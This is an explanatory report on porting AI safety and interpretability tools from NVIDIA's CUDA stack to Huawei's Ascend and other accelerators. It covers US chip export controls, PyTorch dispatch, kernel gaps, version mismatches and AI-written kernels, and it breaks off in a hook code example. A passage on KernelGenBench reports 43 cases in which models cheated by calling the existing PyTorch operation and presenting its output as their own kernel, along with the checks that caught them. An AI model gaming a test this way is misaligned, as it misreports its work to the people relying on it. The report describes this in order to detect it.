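# How AI safety and interpretability tools spread across national hardware ecosystems

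## Safety tools, accelerators and the split between hardware stacks

AI safety tools are programs for finding out how an AI model behaves, seeing what goes on inside it, or changing it so that it does less harm. One example is a script that asks a chatbot questions about nerve agents and scores the answers. Another is a library that records a model's internal numbers while the model processes a sentence. Researchers publish many of these tools for free, and people in Shenzhen can download them as easily as people in San Francisco.

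Safety tools are easier to share than the hardware they run on. Most researchers wrote and tested their tools on accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) from the American company NVIDIA, using CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best accelerators to China, and China has used funding and political pressure to promote its own chips, most prominently Huawei's Ascend family. Ascend chips, which Huawei calls NPUs (neural processing units), use a separate platform called CANN and don't run CUDA programs. A hardware stack is an accelerator together with the drivers, compilers, libraries and frameworks that make it usable. There are now several stacks, divided partly by country.

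Whether safety tools run on chips other than NVIDIA's is a separate question from whether the split between hardware stacks slows the spread of safety methods. A tool might run well on an Ascend chip and still have no users in China, because no regulator asks for it and no manager pays for it. Or it might crash on an Ascend chip at first, but the delay might be short because an engineer can fix it in an afternoon. A Chinese laboratory might also have NVIDIA chips and not need to adapt the tool at all.

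### From a line of Python to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a single multiplication is enough to show the layers of a stack. Suppose a researcher's Python script contains the line `y = x @ W`. Here x holds a passage of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), each as a list of 4,096 numbers, and W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters that the model learned in training. Each entry of the result is a sum of products:

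$$y_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{4096} x_{ik} W_{kj}$$

The whole table takes about 8.6 billion multiplications. Python is far too slow for that, so the work goes down to the chip.

The top layer is the framework, usually PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta. PyTorch labels every array with the device that holds it. When the script reaches the multiplication, PyTorch checks the label ("cuda" for NVIDIA, "npu" for Ascend) and sends the operation to the matching backend, the part of the framework that serves one type of accelerator. NVIDIA's backend is part of PyTorch, while Ascend's is a separate package, torch_npu, maintained by Huawei. Users have to install a version of torch_npu that is compatible with both PyTorch and CANN.

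The backend then calls a library of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator. For matrix multiplication, this library is cuBLAS on NVIDIA hardware and the operator library inside CANN on Ascend. Each library has several kernels for the same multiplication and selects one based on matrix size and number format. The chip's fast memory is much too small to hold the whole matrices, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and works through a few at a time.

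NVIDIA and Ascend chips arrange their arithmetic units differently. An NVIDIA chip multiplies matrix tiles in tensor cores, which share their processing blocks with the units for ordinary arithmetic. Ascend has separate "cube" cores for matrix tiles and "vector" cores for most other arithmetic. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports tests of a recent Ascend 950PR with 28 cube cores and 128 GiB of memory, in which timings indicated two vector cores for each cube core. Developers have to rewrite a kernel tuned to one of these layouts before using it on the other.

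Below the kernels are the runtime, which puts each kernel in a queue, and the driver, which delivers it to the chip. Python immediately gets back a reference to y and moves on to the next line without waiting for the result. The numbers stay in the accelerator's memory until the script needs them, for example for a print statement or a safety tool.

Porting a tool means making software written for one stack run correctly on another. If the tool's script contains only ordinary PyTorch operations, changing "cuda" to "npu" should be most of the work. Porting takes more work if the tool brings its own CUDA kernels or uses an operation for which Huawei has no kernel. A port that runs may still give slightly different numbers, because the chip rounds as it adds and the two libraries can add those 4,096 products in a different order. This can change the last digits of y.

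### What a tool needs from the model

How much of the hardware stack a safety tool has to work with depends on the access it needs to the model. Most safety evaluations (structured tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously) need only text. The evaluator sends a prompt over the internet and scores the answer. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can run on a laptop while the model runs in a data centre on another continent. The evaluator may not know which chip produced the answer. Someone still has to get the model running on that chip and pay for the computing time, but the developer has usually done so already to offer a product.

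Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs activations: the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output, such as y in the example above. Researchers get at them with hooks, pieces of code attached to a point inside the model. A hook can read. A linear probe, for instance, takes an activation vector h and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into a probability, say the probability that the model is lying, and w and b come from labelled examples. A hook can also write, as in steering, where the researcher replaces h with h + αv to push the model in some direction v. Either way the researcher needs the model's parameters, or a developer willing to run the hook for them. The easiest source is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

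The researcher also needs a stack that keeps h as a separate object. In eager mode, PyTorch runs one operation at a time, so the researcher can read h. In graph mode, a compiler merges many operations into one program before running them, and h may exist only inside a kernel, where the researcher can't read it. Software that serves models to customers often merges operations this way because it saves time, so a model can answer millions of users on an Ascend cluster and still be awkward to study there.

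Safety post-training asks the most of the hardware. Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on text, and developers use it, among other things, to make the model refuse harmful requests. To change W, the chip must work out how the training loss L responds to each parameter, and that adds two further multiplications to the original one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,W^{\top}$$

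Every operation in the model needs a backward version of this kind and a kernel to run it. A large model also runs across hundreds of chips, which have to exchange results at every step through NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, or Huawei's equivalent, HCCL. An error in any of these parts can corrupt a run's results without stopping it.

Some methods don't fit a single category, and their portability depends on their most demanding step. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few features people can often interpret, has to be trained, but the large model under study only has to run forwards. Some automated attacks on a model's refusals need the backward calculation but never change a parameter. An evaluator testing whether a criminal could remove the refusals from an open-weight model has to train it, although the final test involves only text.

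### US chip controls since October 2022

The controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued a rule that cut China off from NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that stayed within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those versions too. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary for exporters, lists a worldwide licence requirement for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. From November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence, as its parent did.

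BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) covers two inputs to China's own chips, manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor). The rule affects Ascend chips more than NVIDIA's.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a tiered worldwide licensing system and added a control on the parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In April it had begun requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July.

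The current policy on direct sales dates from January 15, 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200 or AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, has about 36,000, so Blackwell chips don't qualify. The seller must also show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, ship no more than half as many chips to China as to US customers, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The buyer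 must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Few H200s have reached mainland China under this rule, and US restrictions are no longer the main reason. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that exports were still trivial. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

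ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays Reuters, says about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington has presumably already approved their export. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler, the BIS chief, pressing staff to speed up approvals. NVIDIA's forecast for the quarter that ends in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to the summary in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So the split between stacks is partly China's own choice, not only a result of American controls.

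Chinese companies have also been able to use American chips by renting them. The 2023 rule governs who receives a chip, so it does not cover a customer who uses one remotely in a Malaysian data centre. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are, but it let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

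A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets the rental of chips. Its stated purpose, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to train advanced models on US chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in those countries or Macau. Linked data centres are counted together toward that threshold.

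Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which come to about 32 million TPP. The limit is therefore too low for a frontier training run, but an interpretability group that wants a few dozen chips fits under it easily, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers have already used it up.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The same rule extends licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally repeals most of the 2025 diffusion framework. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. No one yet knows how much offshore computing Chinese laboratories will lose.

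### What Chinese laboratories train on

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) talked to practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July for *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Several described Huawei's accelerators as roughly two generations behind the leading chips, and one rated them "less than H100". Graylin concludes that frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class hardware that Chinese laboratories reach through offshore partners.

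This is conference talk from unnamed people, many of whom want the controls lifted and so have reason to play up the shortage. They have much less reason to play up their dependence on rented American chips, since doing so invites the kind of rule that followed in November. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, offers some corroboration. It describes how the Singapore company Megaspeed supplies Chinese companies with computing power from NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The US authorities are investigating Megaspeed on suspicion that it also diverted chips to China itself.

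A Chinese team that trains on rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia has the same hardware stack as a team in California, so it can download the same safety tools and run them unchanged. For now, the hardware split matters mostly when the finished model moves to Chinese chips to serve customers. Ascend chips have so far been used mostly for this stage. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers do well at inference (running a trained model) and struggle with training.

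Some developers do train models on Ascend. Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on it, and Zhipu AI, a Beijing laboratory known abroad as Z.ai, trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on it. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government, as reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The government described the run as full-parameter post-training, meaning that it could adjust every parameter and not just a small add-on. This example bears most directly on safety because models learn to refuse requests during post-training. It shows that the tools for post-training work on Ascend at very large scale, but not that anyone used them there for safety.

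Huawei tries to make up for its weaker individual chips by linking more of them. At the Shanghai conference it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips so that software can treat them as one machine. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to do more training, and a poor way to reduce the cost of each answer. The display does not show, however, that a large model has been trained on the SuperPoD.

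DeepSeek may train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a report in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources on November 3. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, specifies the Ascend 950 and a 2027 date. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but it released versions of its own low-level software for Ascend at the end of September, which is consistent with it. Shan and Patel also expect DeepSeek to be working mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027. Such plans often slip. If V5 is trained on Ascend, safety researchers at DeepSeek will have to port their tools during flagship training and not only afterwards. The November rule gives other Chinese laboratories a reason to follow DeepSeek.

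### The other stacks

Huawei and NVIDIA's other rivals fall into two groups. Some are national stacks, which Chinese industrial policy supports as replacements for imports. Customers often buy these because they can't get NVIDIA's best chips or feel pressure to avoid them. The others are commercial alternatives, which customers choose over NVIDIA on price, supply or fit.

| Maker | Accelerator | Software platform | Type |
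|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | MLU | NeuWare | National (China) |
| Moore Threads | MTT series | MUSA | National (China) |
| Biren | BR series | BIRENSUPA | National (China) |
| MetaX | C series | MXMACA | National (China) |
| AMD | Instinct | ROCm | Commercial (US) |
| Google | TPU | XLA, often through the JAX framework | Commercial (US) |
| Amazon Web Services | Trainium | Neuron | Commercial (US) |

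Chinese laboratories cannot avoid the export controls by switching from Nvidia to another American chipmaker. BIS's January rule lists AMD's MI325X alongside Nvidia's H200, and the performance limits apply to chips from any maker. Chinese chipmakers each have their own platform, so a toolmaker cannot support them all with one port. Moore Threads and MetaX, however, have kept their platforms close to CUDA so that programmers can reuse existing code.

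The commercial alternatives also help to separate the effect of unfamiliar hardware from the effect of a national border. Google DeepMind does much of its safety research on TPUs, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, trains on TPUs and Trainium as well as on NVIDIA chips. Neither company has had to give up interpretability or safety training as a result, though both can pay engineers to adapt the tools they need. If a method reaches TPUs within months and Ascend only after years, the lack of CUDA can't fully explain the delay, because TPUs don't have it either.

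## How PyTorch code reaches a chip not made by NVIDIA

Most safety tools are PyTorch programs, so on an Ascend chip they depend on torch_npu, the package that connects PyTorch to CANN. A simple script needs only a few words changed. Ports usually get stuck on operations for which Ascend has no kernel, or on incompatible package versions. During 2026, DeepSeek and Huawei released software that provides many of the missing kernels, and AI agents became good enough to write some of the rest.

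### Changing the device name

Installation runs from the bottom of the stack upwards. The researcher installs Huawei's driver and firmware, then CANN with its kernels, then PyTorch (the ordinary build without CUDA will do) and finally torch_npu. Suppose the tool contains the multiplication from the previous section, written for NVIDIA:

```python
import torch

x = torch.randn(512, 4096, dtype=torch.float16, device="cuda")
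W = torch.randn(4096, 4096, dtype=torch.float16, device="cuda")
y = x @ W
torch.cuda.synchronize()  # wait until the chip has finished
```

The Ascend version looks like this:

```python
import torch
import torch_npu

x = torch.randn(512, 4096, dtype=torch.float16, device="npu")
W = torch.randn(4096, 4096, dtype=torch.float16, device="npu")
y = x @ W
torch.npu.synchronize()
```

The line that performs the computation is the same in both. For long scripts that mention "cuda" in many places, torch_npu includes a module, `transfer_to_npu`, that redirects `torch.cuda` calls to `torch.npu` while the script runs. The module doesn't work on kernels that a tool includes in CUDA's own language.

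This works because PyTorch looks up each operation in a table before running it. Each row of the table is an operation, such as `aten::mm` for multiplying two matrices (ATen is PyTorch's internal library of operations). Each column is a dispatch key, a label such as CPU or CUDA, and each cell holds the function that carries out the operation on that type of device. PyTorch's developers keep a spare column, PrivateUse1, for backends that other organisations develop, rather than maintaining one for every chipmaker. When Python imports torch_npu, the package renames this column "npu" and fills its cells with Huawei's functions, without changing PyTorch's own code.

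On Ascend, the line `y = x @ W` then goes through these steps:

1. Python's `@` calls PyTorch's general multiplication function, which for two matrices comes down to `aten::mm`.
2. If the model is training, PyTorch records what it will need for the backward calculation.
3. PyTorch reads the device label on x and W and finds torch_npu's function in the "npu" column.
4. That function reserves memory for y and calls CANN to find out how much temporary space the operation needs for these shapes and this number format.
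5. CANN selects a kernel, and torch_npu puts it in the chip's queue.

AMD's build of PyTorch keeps the device name "cuda" because AMD's ROCm platform closely imitates CUDA. Many scripts therefore run on AMD chips without edits. PyTorch programs on Google's TPUs have mostly used a separate library, PyTorch/XLA. It collects operations and compiles them into one program before running them, so the first run with each new input shape is slow.

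### When Ascend has no kernel for an operation

An empty cell in the "npu" column is often harmless, because PyTorch builds many of its operations out of simpler ones and can run them if Ascend has kernels for the simpler ones. Otherwise the script may stop with an error that names the missing operation. Sometimes the kernel exists but doesn't support the number format in use, such as 64-bit floating point, and converting the array to another format fixes the problem.

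torch_npu can also fall back to the CPU. It prints a warning, copies the inputs from the accelerator to the computer's main memory, runs PyTorch's CPU version and copies the result back. The answer is right, but the copying can take longer than the rest of the work. The array x above takes up 4.2 megabytes. Over a link that carries 25 gigabytes per second, each copy takes about 0.17 milliseconds, so the round trip takes 0.34. An accelerator that manages 300 trillion operations per second needs only about 0.06 milliseconds for the whole multiplication. One such fallback in each layer of a 60-layer model adds 20 milliseconds to every pass, before the CPU has done any arithmetic. Nobody would notice this in a probe that runs once on a thousand sentences. It would ruin a project that has to process billions of tokens.

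For operations that matter to speed, somebody has to write a kernel, traditionally in Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, a Huawei test suite for AI-written kernels, explain why a translation from CUDA isn't enough. The programmer has to decide how to cut the data into tiles, which of several on-chip buffers each tile passes through, and how to keep the vector and cube cores busy at the same time. On the Ascend 910B2, six types of unit work in parallel: the cube cores, the vector cores and four that mainly move data. The slowest unit sets the pace, so the shortest possible running time is

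$$T = \min_{\delta}\, \max_{k}\, t_k(\delta)$$

where $t_k$ is the time that unit k needs and δ is a way of writing the kernel: its tile sizes, its schedule and the number of cores it uses. Gao and colleagues calculated this limit for 1,060 test cases from the chip's published peak rates. The engines that move data were the bottleneck in 63% of cases, the vector cores in 26% and the cube cores in 11%.

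A programmer porting a kernel to this chip will therefore spend much of their time working out how to move data. The details are specific to Ascend. For example, the 910B2 moves data at full speed only when each row's length is a multiple of 512 bytes. A row of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, which is 16 times 512. A row of 4,097 leaves one number over, which the chip has to handle separately.

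Sometimes CANN already has the kernel and only the connection to PyTorch is missing. *torchtitan-npu*, Huawei's plug-in for the PyTorch large-model training library torchtitan, includes a thin layer that lets Python call CANN operations torch_npu doesn't offer yet. Its developers describe this layer as temporary. The plug-in also replaces whole parts of a model with versions made for Ascend, after PyTorch has built the model and before torchtitan spreads it over many chips, so the model's own code needn't change. A safety tool that looks for the original parts by name may have trouble finding them.

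New model designs create new gaps in support. VeOmni's *Get Started with Ascend NPU*, the guide to a training framework from ByteDance, lists Alibaba's Qwen3 as supported without special conditions. The newer Qwen3.5 needs separate Ascend kernels for GatedDeltaNet, a component that does part of the job of attention, and the developers had not finished their general end-to-end tests of it. Gao and colleagues see this as a lasting problem because each model family brings new kinds of attention and new number formats, and they think engineers can't write Ascend kernels by hand fast enough to keep up.

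### Counting the gaps

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tried to measure how much of a framework still works on a different chip. They compared NVIDIA GPUs with Google's TPUs, using PyTorch and two Google frameworks, TensorFlow and JAX. They used a large collection of Python files from GitHub to work out how often programmers use each function. They then took the 20 most common functions in each framework and five random ones from each tenth of the frequency ranking, so that the sample included rare functions. For PyTorch, this gave 63 of 2,898 functions. They adapted each framework's own tests for these functions and gave every test up to 15 minutes on each chip.

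On NVIDIA hardware, 92% of the PyTorch functions passed their tests. On the TPU, only 57% passed, while 27% failed some tests and 17% failed completely. The last two figures add up to the paper's best-known result, that frameworks can lose more than 40% of their key functions on other hardware. "Lose" is a bit strong, because most of those functions still worked for some inputs. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Of PyTorch's top 20, 46% failed at least partly on the TPU, and none did on the GPU. Across all the frameworks, the most common reason for failure was that nobody had written a kernel for the operation.

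Mince and colleagues also found that 81.4% of the PyTorch functions ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting a small array with `torch.argsort` took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. These figures are a poor guide to the speed of a large model, because the tests were so small that fixed overhead took up most of the running time. That overhead probably includes the time PyTorch/XLA spends compiling. A convolution that took 46 milliseconds on the GPU took 67 on the TPU, only about one and a half times as long.

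The study did not cover Ascend, and its percentages are out of date because it used PyTorch 1.12 and early TPUs. Its comparison between frameworks is still useful for judging Ascend. On the same TPUs, 97% of the JAX functions passed, and nearly all of them ran faster than on the GPU. Google built JAX with TPUs in mind, while PyTorch added TPU support later, through a separate library. The chips could do the work, but PyTorch lacked the software for it. PyTorch's Ascend support also comes from a separate library, torch_npu, which, unlike JAX, has to keep up with every change PyTorch's developers make.

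### Version sets and the delay behind vLLM

torch_npu contains compiled code that calls PyTorch's internal functions, which change from one release to the next. It also calls CANN's kernels by name, so an older CANN may not have the ones it needs. A further package, triton-ascend, compiles kernels written in the Triton language and depends on the other packages. VeOmni's guide therefore advises users to treat PyTorch, torch_npu, CANN and triton-ascend as "one compatibility set". NVIDIA users have to match versions as well, but PyTorch's developers build and test each release against CUDA themselves.

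The required versions differ between programs. VeOmni 0.1.0 needs version 2.7.1 of both PyTorch and torch_npu, while its development version needs 2.10.0 of both. The July release candidate of vLLM Ascend, the Ascend plug-in for the widely used model-running program vLLM, also needs PyTorch 2.10.0, but with a later build of torch_npu and a slightly newer version of CANN. A researcher who wants to train with one program and run the result with the other will probably keep two installations.

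For one release candidate in April, vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026) recommend a build of torch_npu that the normal installer could not find, so users had to download it by hand. Users who had already moved to CANN 9.0.0 needed a different build. triton-ascend could also crash while compiling, and the fix was to install a particular development version and delete its stored files. These steps aren't hard for an engineer who works with Ascend every day, but a safety researcher who just wants to run a downloaded tool could easily spend a day on them.

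vLLM also gives a way to measure how far Ascend support trails behind. Its own version 0.13.0 came out around December 19, 2025, and the final Ascend version followed on February 6, 2026. That is 12 days in December, 31 in January and 6 in February, or 49 days. For version 0.15.0, which vLLM released at the end of January, a release candidate (a test version) for Ascend appeared about four weeks later, on February 27. No final version followed.

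| vLLM version | First Ascend release candidate (2026) | Final Ascend release, as of August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15.0 | February 27 | None |
| 0.16.0 | March 9 | None |
| 0.17.0 | March 15 | None |
| 0.18.0 | April 1 | April 30 |
| 0.19.1 | April 30 | None |
| 0.20.2 | June 3 | None |
| 0.21.0 | June 16 | None |
| 0.22.1 | June 30 | None |
| 0.23.0 | July 20 | None |

The plug-in's developers release a candidate every 18 days on average, but final versions are much rarer. The final version of 0.18.0 came 29 days after its first candidate, so it trailed vLLM's own release by at least that long. The developers published a candidate for 0.19.1 the same day, so vLLM was already past 0.18.0. A user who installs only final versions was five versions behind by July 20, and by August 26 had been waiting 118 days for the next one.

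The length of the delay therefore depends on how much risk a user accepts. The known problems listed for vLLM Ascend's July release candidate include memory use that grows with DeepSeek V4 Pro until the service fails. With an earlier candidate, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 could fail in full graph mode, and the developers suggested compiling the model in pieces or returning to eager mode. Some listed problems produce wrong answers without an error message, which is worse for an evaluator than a crash. The final version of 0.18.0 also had a few of these silent errors.

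Ascend support doesn't always come last. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei documented support for it from the first day, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, did not work well with the model, and neither did AMD's ROCm. SemiAnalysis's staff fixed part of NVIDIA's kernel code. V4 is a favourable case for Ascend because DeepSeek and Huawei work closely together, but vLLM Ascend still did not include end-to-end support for the model in a numbered release until June 3, more than a month after the launch.

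### DeepSeek's kernels and the languages behind them

Chipmakers and AI laboratories are trying to avoid rewriting each kernel for every chip. One way is to write kernels in a higher-level language than CUDA or Ascend C. Triton, which Philippe Tillet began as a doctoral student at Harvard and later developed at OpenAI, is one such language. The programmer describes the steps for each tile: load a piece of x and a piece of W, multiply them, add the result to a running total, and store the total at the end. A compiler for each chip then divides the work among the cores. TileLang is similar but gives the programmer more control over where data is stored on the chip.

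DeepSeek has bet on TileLang. On September 30, 2026 it released an Ascend version of the language together with five libraries:

| Library | What it does |
|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices |
| DeepEP | Exchanges data between many chips |
| TileKernels | Does vector arithmetic and memory access |
| FlashMLA | Computes sparse attention, which skips most of a long text |
| DeepSelect | Picks out the data that later steps need |

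In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, written for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 龙 (2026) reported DeepSeek's statement that each library matches one the company had already released for NVIDIA. DeepSeek had written most of the operations for training its V4 models in TileLang, and it now has a fast Ascend version of every one of them. The Ascend compiler wraps Ascend C, so programmers can avoid that low-level language, and DeepSeek says they lose no speed by doing so. DeepSeek also reported that the libraries came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. These are DeepSeek's statements about its own software, but the code is public and anyone with an Ascend 950 can check them.

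Huawei's engineers helped with the work. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) describes a joint system of 128 Ascend 950 chips for which the two companies tuned computation and communication. Shan and Patel see the release as part of a trade between DeepSeek, which can't buy enough computing power, and Huawei, which has no frontier laboratory of its own to prove that its chips can train and run leading models.

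On December 1 DeepSeek followed up with DeepInfer, a program for running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as the code DeepSeek uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend. Chu's report for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), adds that DeepInfer supports both the Ascend 950 and NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation chips. The public version does offline inference, meaning it processes a batch of prompts and does not serve live users.

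Offline inference on two kinds of chip is close to what a safety evaluator needs. A team could use the same program to run the same prompts through the same model on both stacks, then compare the answers. For now, the public version supports only V4.1 Flash, and the Ascend 950 is the only Huawei chip Chu mentions. Teams with older Ascend chips or other models still need vLLM Ascend or similar software. The September libraries probably matter more for safety training and interpretability, because other programmers can build on them, including for operations that DeepSeek never needed.

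### Kernels written by AI

AI agents can now do much of this work. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao et al., 2026) had agents write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six kinds of chip: NVIDIA's, those of the Chinese makers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two whose makers the paper could not name for commercial reasons. Fifty of the operations were those that appear most often in a large set of open models, and the other 60 were rarer. Agents had 30 minutes for each kernel, during which they could compile it, run it, read the errors and try again. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test, across different array shapes, number formats and memory layouts.

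The table compares Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with AutoKernel, an agent specialised in kernels. Claude Code ran Opus 4.6, and AutoKernel ran Zhipu's GLM-5.0. Speeds are averaged over the kernels that worked, and a speed of 1 means the new kernels were as fast as the existing ones on that chip.

| Chip | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
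| NVIDIA | 92% | 0.86 | 87% |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% |
| Unnamed chip A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% |
| Unnamed chip B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% |

The stronger combination of agent and model lost little accuracy on non-NVIDIA chips. Most agents ran only once on each operation, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful, but AutoKernel's fall from 87% to 25% is far too large to be chance. The chips' software caused some of the problems. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers, and at least 10 of the 110 operations ran into missing features on Iluvatar. On chip A, Claude Code's kernels were nearly always correct but ran at less than a fifth of the normal speed, so a shared language doesn't guarantee a fast kernel.

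On chips not made by NVIDIA, Claude Code used between 1.27 and 2.06 times as many tokens as on NVIDIA chips and took up to twice as long. It used the most on chip A, 173 million tokens over 18 hours. The whole study used about 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.30 per million tokens. At that price, the 98 working kernels for chip A would have cost about $230. The actual cost was probably higher, because Opus costs more than most models in the study, but it would still be tiny compared with an engineer's salary. On NVIDIA chips, Claude Code got 68% of 50 harder, specialised vLLM operations right, including forms of attention, compared with 92% of ordinary PyTorch operations.

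That study names no Ascend chips, but Gao and colleagues summarise results for Ascend. Models initially do worse there because Ascend's programming methods are much less widely known than CUDA or Triton. One system, EvoKernel, raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11% to 83% by giving frontier models a memory of what had worked before. Another, AscendKernelGen, trained a model on worked examples and feedback from real chips. On medium-difficulty tasks, the share for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from 0% to 95.5%. A kernel that compiles may still compute the wrong thing, and Gao and colleagues note that many tests in AscendKernelGen's benchmark used a single fixed input shape. Both teams wrote or assembled their own tests, which is why Huawei wants CANN Bench to serve as a common benchmark. Research on agents for Ascend has continued, for example in *CANNBot-CAKE*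 (2026).

Zang and colleagues also caught 43 attempts in which a model cheated by not writing the kernel, for instance by calling the existing PyTorch operation and passing off its output as the kernel's. One of their checks replaces the new kernel with an empty one and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the new kernel wasn't producing it. Another check reads the chip's activity log, but it worked only on NVIDIA hardware because the other platforms had no equivalent tool. People who use agents to port safety tools need checks like these most on non-NVIDIA chips, where fewer of them are available.

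Developers already use agents for this kind of work. In February, vLLM Ascend's developers added a guide to adapting new models with AI help. A Huawei engineer recently gave CANN's torchtitan plug-in instructions that Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex load automatically, so at least some of the people building China's alternative to CUDA expect to use American coding agents. The published tests used models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since. A missing kernel is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was when Mince and colleagues did their count. The agent still needs an Ascend chip to test its kernels on, and many Western toolmakers don't have one.

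## Running interpretability tools on other accelerators

The core of most interpretability tools is ordinary PyTorch and should need few changes on Ascend, though special array types and hand-written kernels cause some trouble. A harder problem is that the fastest ways of running a model often don't expose the internal values these tools need to read. At least one Chinese library, Llamascopium, offers Ascend as an installation option, but there is little public evidence of how much anyone uses it.

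### Reading and editing an activation

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, such as an attention layer or a whole block of layers. A researcher can attach a function to any module, and PyTorch calls it each time the module finishes. This example assumes that `model.layers[6]` returns a single array:

```python
saved = {}

def hook(module, inputs, output):
    saved["h"] = output.detach().clone()  # read
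    return output + 4.0 * v               # edit

handle = model.layers[6].register_forward_hook(hook)
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

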